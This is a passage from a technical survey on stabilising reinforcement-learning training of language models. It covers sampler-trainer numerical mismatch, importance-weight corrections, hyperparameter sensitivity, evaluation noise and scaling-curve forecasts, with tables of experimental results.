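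With one update per batch, replaying the sampler's routing reduced the mismatch but did not improve the results. Without corrected importance weights, the run collapsed quickly and its entropy dropped sharply, with or without replay. These findings contradict the gains from replay that Ma and colleagues had reported. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the earlier runs were too short, at 180 steps or fewer, and that their more precise sampler made them too mild a test.

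With two updates per batch, replaying the trainer's routing worked best. With four or eight, replaying the sampler's routing worked better, and runs that replayed the trainer's routing eventually became unstable. The likely reason is that replay trains the model with experts it might not choose, so the policy being trained differs from the one that will run. Replaying the trainer's routing avoids this mismatch in the first update of each batch, but that update is a smaller share of training as the number of updates per batch grows.

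The recorded routes also go out of date as the weights change. *PR2* (2026) therefore trains a small predictor of how the routing will evolve. This keeps the routing steady enough for the importance ratios while letting it follow the policy.

### Mismatch is different from policy lag

The sampler and trainer can also compute different probabilities because they hold different weights. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the sampler to finish a batch, and the sampler waits for the next update. This wastes a lot of time when a few rollouts are much longer than the rest. Marek and Ryabinin note that some episodes in agentic coding finish in minutes while others take hours or days. In asynchronous training, both programs keep running, so the trainer learns from rollouts generated with older weights. A policy lag of 8 means the trainer has made eight updates since the sampler generated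 the rollout.

Zheng and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting each token's importance ratio into a product. Here p is the trainer's probability, q is the sampler's, and "old" marks the weights that wrote the rollout:

$$\frac{p^{\text{new}}}{q^{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{p^{\text{old}}}{q^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{p^{\text{new}}}{p^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{lag}}$$

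They argue that the approximation in the previous section, which justifies training on individual tokens, holds only if both factors stay close to 1. Suppose mismatch and lag each multiply every token's ratio by 1.0001. Over 10,000 tokens, the product is about 7.4. Removing either effect completely still leaves a product of about 2.7, so a developer has to control both.

Clipping was designed for lag and works poorly against mismatch. Under lag, a token's ratio leaves the allowed range when training updates have moved the policy too far. But rounding can also push a ratio out of the range, and clipping then discards the token needlessly. In Marek and Ryabinin's Countdown experiments, PPO and DAPO collapsed with an 8-bit sampler but not with a sampler updated only once every 64 steps. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites an extreme case from the company Fireworks, in which clipping discarded about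 45% of the tokens in a run with the model GLM-5.2 and the reward collapsed at around step 20. With matching arithmetic, clipping discarded no tokens and the run stayed stable.

### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies correct the update after the mismatch has occurred, and others reduce the mismatch itself.

| Remedy | Mechanism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance weights | Multiply each token's update by p/q, up to a cap | Leaves some bias |
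| Masking or rejection | Drop tokens or rollouts with a large mismatch | Wastes data and needs tuned thresholds |
| Score centering | Subtract the drift from each update | The sampler must record more probabilities |
| Vocabulary mask | Exclude the same unlikely tokens in both programs | The model can't learn to use excluded tokens |
| FP16 | Round more finely | Covers a narrower range of numbers |
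| Identical kernels | Do the same arithmetic in both programs | Slower computation and more engineering |

An exact correction multiplies each update by p/q, the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's, but this weight can be huge for rare tokens. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the sampler 0.00001, the weight is 100. Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight, and several open-source training libraries adopted it. Zheng and colleagues used a cap of 5. A lower cap reduces variance but adds bias. Li and Liu (2025) describe the underlying trade-off, in which too much variance can halt progress and bias pushes the optimiser toward the wrong solution.

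Rejection applies to the whole rollout. The version from Liu and colleagues takes the geometric mean of a rollout's importance ratios and drops the rollout if the mean is too far from 1. They report that DeepSeek adopted this sequence masking for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the VeXact study, capping token weights and rejecting rollouts with a large total mismatch together nearly matched the results of the zero-mismatch run. Without such a run for comparison, developers have to find the thresholds by trial and error.

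Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract $\bar s$ from each token's gradient, which removes the drift without importance weights. Storing the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. Storing probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens worked as well and changed the running time by less than 1%. They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B with increasingly coarse samplers. In the table, the cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the percentages are training accuracy.

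| Sampler | No correction | Truncated weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | Similar | Similar |
| With a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering still measures the signal on tokens the sampler chose. When the sampler was 64 steps out of date, combining score centering with truncated or masked weights worked best.

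**Masking unlikely tokens.** Another approach is to exclude unlikely tokens, since they have the largest relative errors. Samplers often do this already by drawing only from the most probable tokens. But if the trainer still computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, this creates a new mismatch. Suppose the sampler drops tokens that hold 5% of the probability and scales up the rest. The trainer's probability for every remaining token is then 0.95 times the sampler's, and over 100 tokens these ratios multiply to about 0.006. Yao and colleagues had a related problem and had to modify vLLM because it did not return the adjusted probabilities it had used.

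DeepSeek-V3.2's training avoids the new mismatch by saving the sampler's mask and applying it in the trainer, so both programs use the same set of tokens. Vocabulary pruning goes further by removing very unlikely tokens from the training objective. Like TrufLL's masks, pruning fails if a good solution needs a removed token.

**Finer rounding.** FP16 is a 16-bit format like bfloat16, but it keeps three more binary digits of precision, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are eight times smaller. It can store 2.0078125 from the earlier example exactly. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed using FP16 in both programs. According to Marek and Ryabinin, this greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. The largest number FP16 can store is 65,504, and very small gradients can round to zero, so the training software has to rescale gradients.

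The training and inference programs can produce exactly the same probabilities if they use the same kernels and always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated this in an open-source run with Qwen3 1.7B, and Google's engineers later did the same on 64 TPU chips. The resulting slowdown varies. In Jiang's system, the average training step for the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds, an increase of 25%. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact agreement reduced generation speed by 8.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

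Training and generation are harder to align numerically in some architectures. Models with linear attention, which needs less computation to use earlier text, normally process finished text with one algorithm and generate new tokens with another. An earlier system also used the generation algorithm for the trainer's forward computation, which made training two to three times slower for math and about five times slower for an agent that uses a terminal. Jiang's replacement makes the linear attention layers 1.4 to 1.7 times slower than the unaligned version.

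### REINFORCE Zero

If kernels match exactly, the importance ratio reflects only policy lag. REINFORCE Zero, a method that Nvidia and the company Inferact published in November 2026, takes advantage of this. It uses the basic policy gradient and multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, with no clipping, cap or rejection. Describing the method, Shen, Hu and colleagues explain that this simple correction can handle lag because lag changes the ratios smoothly. Kernel mismatch makes the ratios fluctuate, and the correction does not fix this problem.

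With aligned kernels, the method trained stably for 20,000 updates. It learned with lags of 2 and 8 on mathematical reasoning and with a lag of 64 on tasks where an agent uses tools. Asynchronous training reached 2.40 times the training-step throughput of synchronous training. Both used aligned kernels, so the figure doesn't include the slowdown from aligning them, and a developer moving from ordinary synchronous software would gain somewhat less.

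Marek and Ryabinin describe training with raw importance ratios as unstable, which is why nearly every practical method limits them. REINFORCE Zero suggests that rounding errors, rather than the age of the rollouts, caused this instability. However, REINFORCE Zero weights each token separately, as GRPO does, which leaves some bias. A lag of 64 may therefore be safe with small updates but not with large ones.

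### How much of the instability was numerical?

In some experiments, the numerical mismatch caused nearly all of the instability. The VeXact runs used the same algorithm, data and settings as the vLLM runs but removed the mismatch, and they did not collapse. Zheng and colleagues' basic policy gradient was stable with a correction for the mismatch and collapsed quickly without it. Researchers who saw only the collapse could easily have blamed the algorithm and added more clipping or a stronger penalty.

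Other runs train well despite the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-parameter model trained for 800 steps with an ordinary 8-bit sampler and no correction. In Jiang's comparison, removing the mismatch did not meaningfully increase reward over 50 steps, but that was probably too few to show a difference, since ByteDance's large model began to collapse only after step 280.

Marek and Ryabinin think training length explains much of the disagreement. Drift accumulates, so a mild mismatch may need thousands of steps to do the damage that a severe one does in a hundred. With a truncated-weight method on Countdown, the smallest artificial error caused no collapse, a larger one caused it at about step 180, and the largest at about step 40. But they could not do very long runs, so they used severe errors and short outputs instead. They also cite a Microsoft AI report of runs that diverged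 even though the developers had tried to minimise the mismatch. Slow drift or a different cause could explain these cases, and finding out which would require a long run with exactly zero mismatch.

Identical arithmetic does not remove the other causes of failure. A group in which every rollout fails still provides no learning signal, a common shortcut can displace a better method, and repeated success narrows what the policy tries. Policy lag also remains whenever the software reuses rollouts or trains asynchronously. In the Qwen experiments, stable runs reached similar peak scores whether they made one update per batch or several, and models first fine-tuned on outputs from three different teachers also ended at about the same level. Fixing the numerical problem may therefore let a run reach its highest possible score without raising that limit.

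## Which settings decide whether a run succeeds?

Even when the sampler and the trainer agree exactly, the developer has to choose a learning rate, a clipping range, a KL weight and several other settings. Most of these can be set too high or too low, and the best value of one depends on the others. Published advice conflicts, partly because researchers tested it under different conditions and partly because some reported gains are smaller than the measurement error. In very large experiments, however, progress became predictable once the whole combination of settings was stable.

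| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Slow progress that uses up many rollouts | Updates overshoot and the run collapses |
| Clipping range | Tokens stop contributing after a tiny change | No protection against large updates |
| KL weight | The policy drifts until accuracy falls | The policy stays too close to where it was |
| Group size | Few groups mix right and wrong answers | Fewer different problems per batch |
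| Temperature | Rollouts are nearly identical | More bad tokens and less stable training |
| Updates per batch | Each expensive rollout has little effect | The trainer learns from outdated rollouts |
| Length limit | Sound reasoning gets cut off | Slower progress and more runaway outputs |

### How large must a difference be?

Comparisons between settings often rely on small tests such as AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, varying only the test conditions. One condition was top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

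| What changed | Largest swing in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling the answers | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |

The testing software usually mattered by only one or two points, though one model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored an average of 28.7% on AIME 2024 across ten tests with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The standard error of that average is 4.8/√10 ≈ 1.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 2.1 points. A gap of less than four points could therefore easily be chance, even after ten tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least that many for small benchmarks. They retested models that others had trained from this one with reinforcement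 learning, and most showed no significant gain. The clearest exception, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from base models.

All of that noise comes from testing a fixed set of weights. Retraining the model with another seed adds more. The arithmetic-puzzle runs described earlier gave 7.7% with one seed and 47% with another. Deep reinforcement learning had this problem before it was applied to language models. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that changing only the random seeds could make one algorithm's results on simulated robots look like those of two different algorithms.

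### Learning rate

A simple approximation shows why the best learning rate depends on other settings. Suppose an update moves the weights by η times an estimated gradient, which consists of the true gradient $\bar g$ plus random noise with total variance σ². If the average reward J curves downward at a rate h in every direction, its expected change is

$$\mathbb E[\Delta J]\approx \eta\lVert\bar g\rVert^2-\frac{\eta^2 h}{2}\left(\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\sigma^2\right)$$

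This is largest at

$$\eta^\star=\frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\sigma^2}$$

At twice this rate the expected gain is zero, and above that the update does harm on average. If the noise variance is nine times the squared gradient, the best rate is a tenth of what it would be without noise. In that case, a batch four times as large cuts the variance to a quarter and roughly triples the best rate. Longer outputs add noise, which lowers the best rate. Because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, the formula shows the direction of these effects but can't be used to set the rate.

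Reinforcement learning needs much lower learning rates than supervised training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 10⁻⁶ for GRPO and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning of the same models. Verma's failure catalogue gives a safe range of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for a 14-billion-parameter model and reports that 10⁻⁵ made small models collapse, with entropy failing at about step 30. The catalogue is one practitioner's record from a small set of machines, so its limits are better treated as starting points than as rules. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* kept a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, after a short warm-up, in a run that stayed stable for 7,400 steps, although the catalogue attributes sudden late collapses to holding the rate at its peak and recommends lowering it gradually.

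A lower learning rate may also just delay a collapse. In the asynchronous GRPO experiments described earlier, cutting the rate to a tenth moved the collapse from the first batch to the tenth. For each of the three rates that led to collapse, the rate times the number of updates through the end of the failed batch was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the weights seem to have moved a similar total distance before each collapse.

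### KL weight

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEPO*, provide an unusually detailed sweep of the KL weight. Their method is for training with computers spread across the internet, where rollouts arrive late. It replaces the denominator of each rollout's importance weight with a value shared by the whole group:

$$w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j q_j^2\,/\,\sum_j q_j}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to rollout i. Suppose the sampler gives two rollouts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and the trainer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, while GEPO's are about 1.02 and 0.20. The shared denominator adds bias but keeps a single rollout from dominating the update.

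The sweep trained Qwen3-1.7B with a policy lag of up to 64 updates and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| KL weight | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 38.9 | 25.1 |
| 0.002 | 42.3 | 34.6 |
| 0.004 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| 0.005 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.006 | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| 0.008 | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| 0.010 | 41.4 | 39.7 |

The row for 0.008 must contain an error, because a final score can't be higher than the best one. Each score averages eight answers per question. If single answers vary about as much as in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the standard error is a little under one point. The sweep can hardly distinguish the values from 0.004 to 0.006, but the fall to 25.1 at 0.001 is far too large to be measurement noise. With a weak penalty, most of the loss in score came late in training, so a developer who looked only at best scores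 would underestimate it.

The best KL weight also depends on the rest of the recipe. Verma recommends at least 0.001 to stop the reward from rising while test accuracy falls, yet 0.001 gave the worst final score in the GEPO sweep. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used no KL penalty at all, with a lag of at most eight. The GEPO sweep also used a different penalty from GRPO's, one that doesn't need a separate reference model, so a weight of 0.005 there isn't equivalent to β = 0.005 in GRPO.

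Changing the penalty together with another setting can lead to wrong conclusions about which one mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with no lag and no penalty, its score fell from a best of 44.2 to 19.0 at the end. When they trained the same model with a lag of up to 64 and a penalty of 0.005, its score fell only from 38.9 to 37.7. The penalty is a more likely reason for the smaller drop than the outdated rollouts, since Zhang and colleagues also found that longer lags came with noisier importance weights and larger errors in the estimated objective.

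### Clipping ranges

GRPO usually clips at about 0.2, while Verma gives about 0.0003 for GSPO. The values differ so much because GRPO limits each token's ratio and GSPO limits the average over the whole output. If the mean ratio of a 10,000-token rollout reaches 1.0003, the probability of the whole output has changed by a factor of

$$1.0003^{10{,}000}\approx e^{3}\approx 20$$

With a limit of 0.2, GSPO would not clip this rollout until its probability had grown by a factor of about $10^{792}$, so there would effectively be no clipping. A limit of 0.0003 would be just as bad for GRPO, which would stop strengthening a successful token once its probability had risen by 0.03%.

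Verma reports that using GRPO's clipping value with GSPO produced an invalid loss and an enormous gradient at step 1. The lack of effective clipping may not fully explain the failure, since clipping has little effect on the first update from a new batch. The failure would be easier to explain if the step included several updates or if the software had another fault.

### Updates per batch

The number of updates per batch can change which tokens influence training most. One group of researchers recommends training only on tokens where the model is uncertain, and another recommends reducing the influence of unlikely tokens. Both groups reported gains, although their recommendations are almost opposites, since many of the unlikely tokens come from uncertain steps. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the first group made 16 updates per batch and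 the second made two.

For small changes, the variance of the importance ratio of a token with probability π is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\approx\kappa^2(1-\pi)^2$$

where κ measures how far the updates have shifted the model's raw scores. As with rounding errors, unlikely tokens change most in relative terms. Suppose the ratios are normally distributed around 1 and the upper limit is 1.2. With κ = 0.1, about 2% of tokens with a probability of 0.01 exceed the limit. With κ = 0.4, about 31% do. Tokens with a probability of 0.9 practically never exceed it in either case.

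Clipping affects successful unlikely tokens even more than these percentages suggest, because training pushes their ratios upward. Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient after few updates and make it noisy, so reducing their influence can help. After many updates, likely tokens dominate because clipping has removed much of the unlikely tokens' contribution. The researchers observed this reversal in the gradients of Qwen2.5-7B, and the measured variance closely followed the formula, with a fitted exponent of 1.90 rather than the formula's 2. They grouped tokens with similar probabilities and set each group's clipping limits according to how much its ratios varied. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this outperformed DAPO and CISPO on mathematics, questions about tables and logic puzzles.

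CISPO, which caps each token's importance weight but lets every token contribute to the gradient, can fail outside its usual conditions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* chose it over DAPO and GSPO, with a lag of at most eight updates. When Zhang and colleagues tested it at lags of up to 64, with much shorter outputs, its average score peaked at 34.3 and then fell to 16.3. With a KL penalty added, the final score was 16.9.

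### Group size, batch size and temperature

Group size seems to matter less than its prominence in GRPO suggests, unless the group is very small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with lag, groups of 2, 4 and 8 ended with average scores of 39.0, 42.8 and 43.5. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32, reducing the number of problems as the groups grew to keep the total number of rollouts the same. The training curves were practically identical. That result probably depends on having enough problems the model can sometimes solve. In the puzzle world with two tools, where successes were rare, very large groups did much worse.

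Memory also limits group size when outputs are long. Verma estimates that one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold about 239 rollouts at once with 1,000 tokens of context, but only about seven with 32,000.

The total batch size had a clearer effect. Runs with small batches learned faster at first, but runs with larger batches overtook them and reached higher accuracy. In the small-batch runs, accuracy on held-out problems from the training set also kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving, so tracking only the held-out problems would not have shown this.

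As in Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, higher temperatures made training less stable. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B without lag or a KL penalty at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45.4 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 44.9 | 41.4 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 37.4 |

As the temperature rises, the final scores fall steadily, though the best scores differ by no more than the likely measurement error. Verma recommends temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, which would be a poor choice here. The model already wrote long reasoning, and a 2,048-token limit leaves little room to recover from a bad token. Raising top-p from 0.95 to 1.0 improved the final score from 41.4 to 45.4, possibly because cutting off unlikely tokens in the sampler creates a mismatch with the trainer.

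### Length limits and length penalties

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy. A tight limit also makes the reward less accurate, because a sound derivation that is cut off by the limit is scored as a failure. One remedy, overlong filtering, excludes rollouts that reach the limit from training.

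Whether this filter helps depends on the token limit. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. Many of the rollouts cut off at 8,000 tokens contained reasonable but long arguments, while more of those cut off at 20,000 were repeating themselves and would never have finished.

Rewarding short outputs is riskier. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers, and in some runs added a length term for wrong answers. The table gives the results on MATH-500.

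| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Final accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a non-zero weight collapsed, but so did one of the two with a weight of zero. This comparison alone can't establish a sharp boundary. If the weight had no effect and four of the five runs collapsed anyway, the survivor would be a zero-weight run 40% of the time. The paper's comparison of 11 reward designs is stronger evidence. Designs with a continuous length term for wrong answers consistently collapsed, while those without one were mostly stable.

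A small weight on a length term can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A group of wrong answers normally has no effect on training because its rewards are all equal. A length term makes them differ, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight. If a group has two wrong answers of different lengths, their advantages are 1 and −1 whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.10.

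The direction of the effect is less certain. The paper attributes the collapse to pressure towards shorter wrong answers, but its formula for these runs gives a wrong answer of length ℓ the reward

$$r=-w\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where w is the weight and L the length limit. This reward is higher for longer answers. Either the formula contains a misprint, or the bonus for short correct answers caused most of the shortening. The bonus can clearly do so, since one run collapsed with no length term for wrong answers. The paper's proposed method keeps the bonus but weakens it when accuracy falls. It shortened outputs by 62% while keeping accuracy close to its original level.

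### Why published recipes disagree

Yu and colleagues built DAPO by adding changes to GRPO one at a time. They report scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per question.

| Change added | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignore rollouts that reach the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise outputs gradually as they approach the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
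| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Nine of the 20 points came from better handling of long outputs. Equal token weights added one point, which might be noise, since the measurement error with 32 answers per question is probably about one point. The researchers kept that change mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes were added. Replacing unanimous groups added eight points to a recipe that already contained the other four changes, and might have added more or less to plain GRPO.

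Liu and colleagues tested several such changes separately on problems of varying difficulty. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both base models and versions with further training. Much of the conflicting advice was right only for some combinations of model and problem difficulty.

**Normalisation.** Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, made training more stable on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones. Easy problems produce more groups in which nearly all rollouts get the same result, and division has the largest effect in those groups. It changes a failure's advantage from −0.88 to −2.65 when one of eight rollouts fails, but only from −0.5 to −1 when four fail. Liu and colleagues got more reliable results by subtracting the group's average but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which mixes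 problems of different difficulty.

**Clipping.** Raising the upper clipping limit slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy in the models with further training. In the base models, it had little effect on entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. These models changed so little between updates that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens. The smaller model with further training did best at 0.32, the highest value tested, and the larger one did best at 0.28, the value DAPO used. But DAPO improved a 32-billion-parameter base model by raising the limit, so the type of model can't fully explain the difference.

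**Loss averaging.** Giving every token equal weight in the loss worked better for base models, while giving every rollout equal weight usually worked better for other models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that already reason well don't need the extra weight that equal token weighting gives to long outputs.

A simple PPO-style objective without a value model outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on average with only two changes, the combined normalisation and equal token weights. Further-trained models had less to gain than base models. They improved by only about 2% in the basic runs, which makes it hard to tell a good setting from a poor one.

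Model families can also react differently to the same training recipe. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with the same algorithm. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

### Settings that change the speed and settings that change the ceiling

The strongest case that sensitivity to settings is manageable comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its S-shaped curve separates the accuracy a recipe eventually reaches from how fast it gets there. The distinction matters because short tests can favour a recipe that improves quickly but ends at a lower accuracy.

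Suppose two recipes start at 20% accuracy with a steepness B of 2. The first has a ceiling of 55% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first recipe leads 48% to 34% after 2,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 63% to 55% after 16,000.

In the experiments, the loss function and numerical precision had the largest effects on the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, in both the sampler and the trainer, raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The CISPO and GSPO loss functions reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. The three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally. Sending new weights to the sampler continuously, rather than after each large batch, left the ceiling almost unchanged but allowed runs to reach it with less computation.

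The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants now reached almost the same ceiling. Even 32-bit precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. If the halfway point stayed the same, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more computation. So a setting that decides whether a fragile recipe succeeds can mainly affect efficiency in a robust one. CISPO still had a practical advantage because its results depended less on the exact clipping value.

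Three repeated ScaleRL runs had fitted ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of their average, so the researchers treat differences of up to two points as noise. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The original GRPO-like recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many outputs exceeded the length limit. A curve fitted before then could not have predicted this, so these forecasts are reliable only for recipes that remain stable.

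The choice of curve also matters. Fitted to the same first half of the large run, a power law predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%, while the S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%, close to the level where the run was flattening out. The S-curve has its own weakness early on. Near its midpoint it is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation:

$$R_C\approx\frac{R_0+A}{2}+\frac{(A-R_0)B}{4}\ln\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}$$

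A straight line has only a slope and a height, which aren't enough to determine the ceiling A, the steepness B and the midpoint $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. A curve with a high ceiling and low steepness can look the same as one with a lower ceiling and greater steepness until they start to flatten.

Cheng and colleagues encountered this limit in October 2026. They compared the S-shaped curve with one that rises by a constant amount each time computation doubles. In mathematics, the fitted curves predicted reliably up to about twice the computation used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning were noisier, and the plateau appeared only late in training. Their runs lasted 200 steps, compared with 7,400 in the largest ScaleRL run, so they had much less of the curve to fit.

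### The cost of cautious settings

Developers can avoid many collapses with a low learning rate and few updates per batch, but they then need more rollouts to make the same progress. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, ICLR 2026) presents a method meant to avoid this trade-off, called Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO). CAPO estimates how the objective curves around the current weights, which is the quantity h in the learning-rate formula above. It uses this estimate to identify the tokens that would contribute to unstable updates and leaves them out.

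CAPO removed fewer than 8% of tokens and remained stable under aggressive settings that made the other methods fail badly. On standard mathematics benchmarks, it needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary GRPO, but the reduction could be much smaller relative to a recipe as carefully tuned as ScaleRL.

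## Is training on direct answers more stable?

Each cause of instability described so far should be weaker when a model outputs only its answer. A few tokens from a small set are easy to explore, vary little in length, and give rounding errors few steps over which to compound. The score also applies to everything the model wrote. In experiments with questions about images, small models learned faster this way and often scored higher. There is much less evidence about stability. Several comparisons used a "non-thinking" mode in which the model still reasoned, and no experiment below included enough runs of both kinds to compare how often they collapse.

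### Exact updates for small answer sets

When a question has only a few possible answers, the training software doesn't need to sample. It can read off the model's probability for every answer and add up the expected reward and its gradient:

$$J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,r_a,\qquad \nabla J=\sum_a r_a\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

Here x is the question and $r_a$ is the reward for answer a. *BinaryPPO* (2026) treats the simplest case, a language model as a policy over two labels. Calculating the gradient exactly removes the randomness of sampling answers, so the only randomness left is in which problems enter the batch.

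If only one answer $a^\star$ is correct, a single term remains:

$$\nabla J=\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x)$$

The software then needs only the probability of the reference answer, however many wrong answers exist. Suppose that probability is p = 0.01. A group of 16 samples misses the right answer 85% of the time, and without a baseline the noise in the estimated gradient, relative to its true size, is

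$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Gp}}\approx 2.5$$

Bringing the noise down to a tenth of the signal would take 9,900 samples. The exact calculation takes one pass through the model.

Even an exact update is small when the model gives the right answer a low probability p. The gradient on that answer's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the softmax trap remains. Dividing the gradient by p strengthens the update for unlikely answers, but the result is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x)$, the supervised fine-tuning update. Exact reinforcement learning on direct answers is therefore supervised fine-tuning with each problem weighted by p, which favors problems the model is already more likely to get right. The two methods differ beyond this weighting only when several answers are acceptable or the rewards are graded.

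### Likelihood rewards for written reasoning

With a chain of thought z before the answer, the expected reward becomes

$$J=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$$

The sum now runs over every possible chain, and even the effective output space contains far too many chains to add up. The second factor is still easy to calculate, and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards that use it. After the model samples a chain, the software feeds the reference answer to the model and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. The reward is either this probability or its logarithm.

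The plain probability of the right answer, which an earlier method called VeriFree introduced, has the same average as a right-or-wrong score but less variance. Suppose half of the chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The right-or-wrong score then has a variance of 0.24, and the probability has a variance of 0.09. If the two halves instead lead to the right answer 99% and 1% of the time, the variance falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, because each chain almost determines whether the answer is right and there is little randomness left to remove.

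The logarithm has a gradient with two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_z[\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)]=\mathbb E_z\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first part is reinforcement learning on the chain, with its usual noise. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the answer, so the answer tokens again get exact credit. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set for two 3-billion-parameter models, both when the model always picks its most probable answer token and when it samples.

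| Training | Llama, most probable | Llama, sampled | Qwen, most probable | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 16.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 12.0% |

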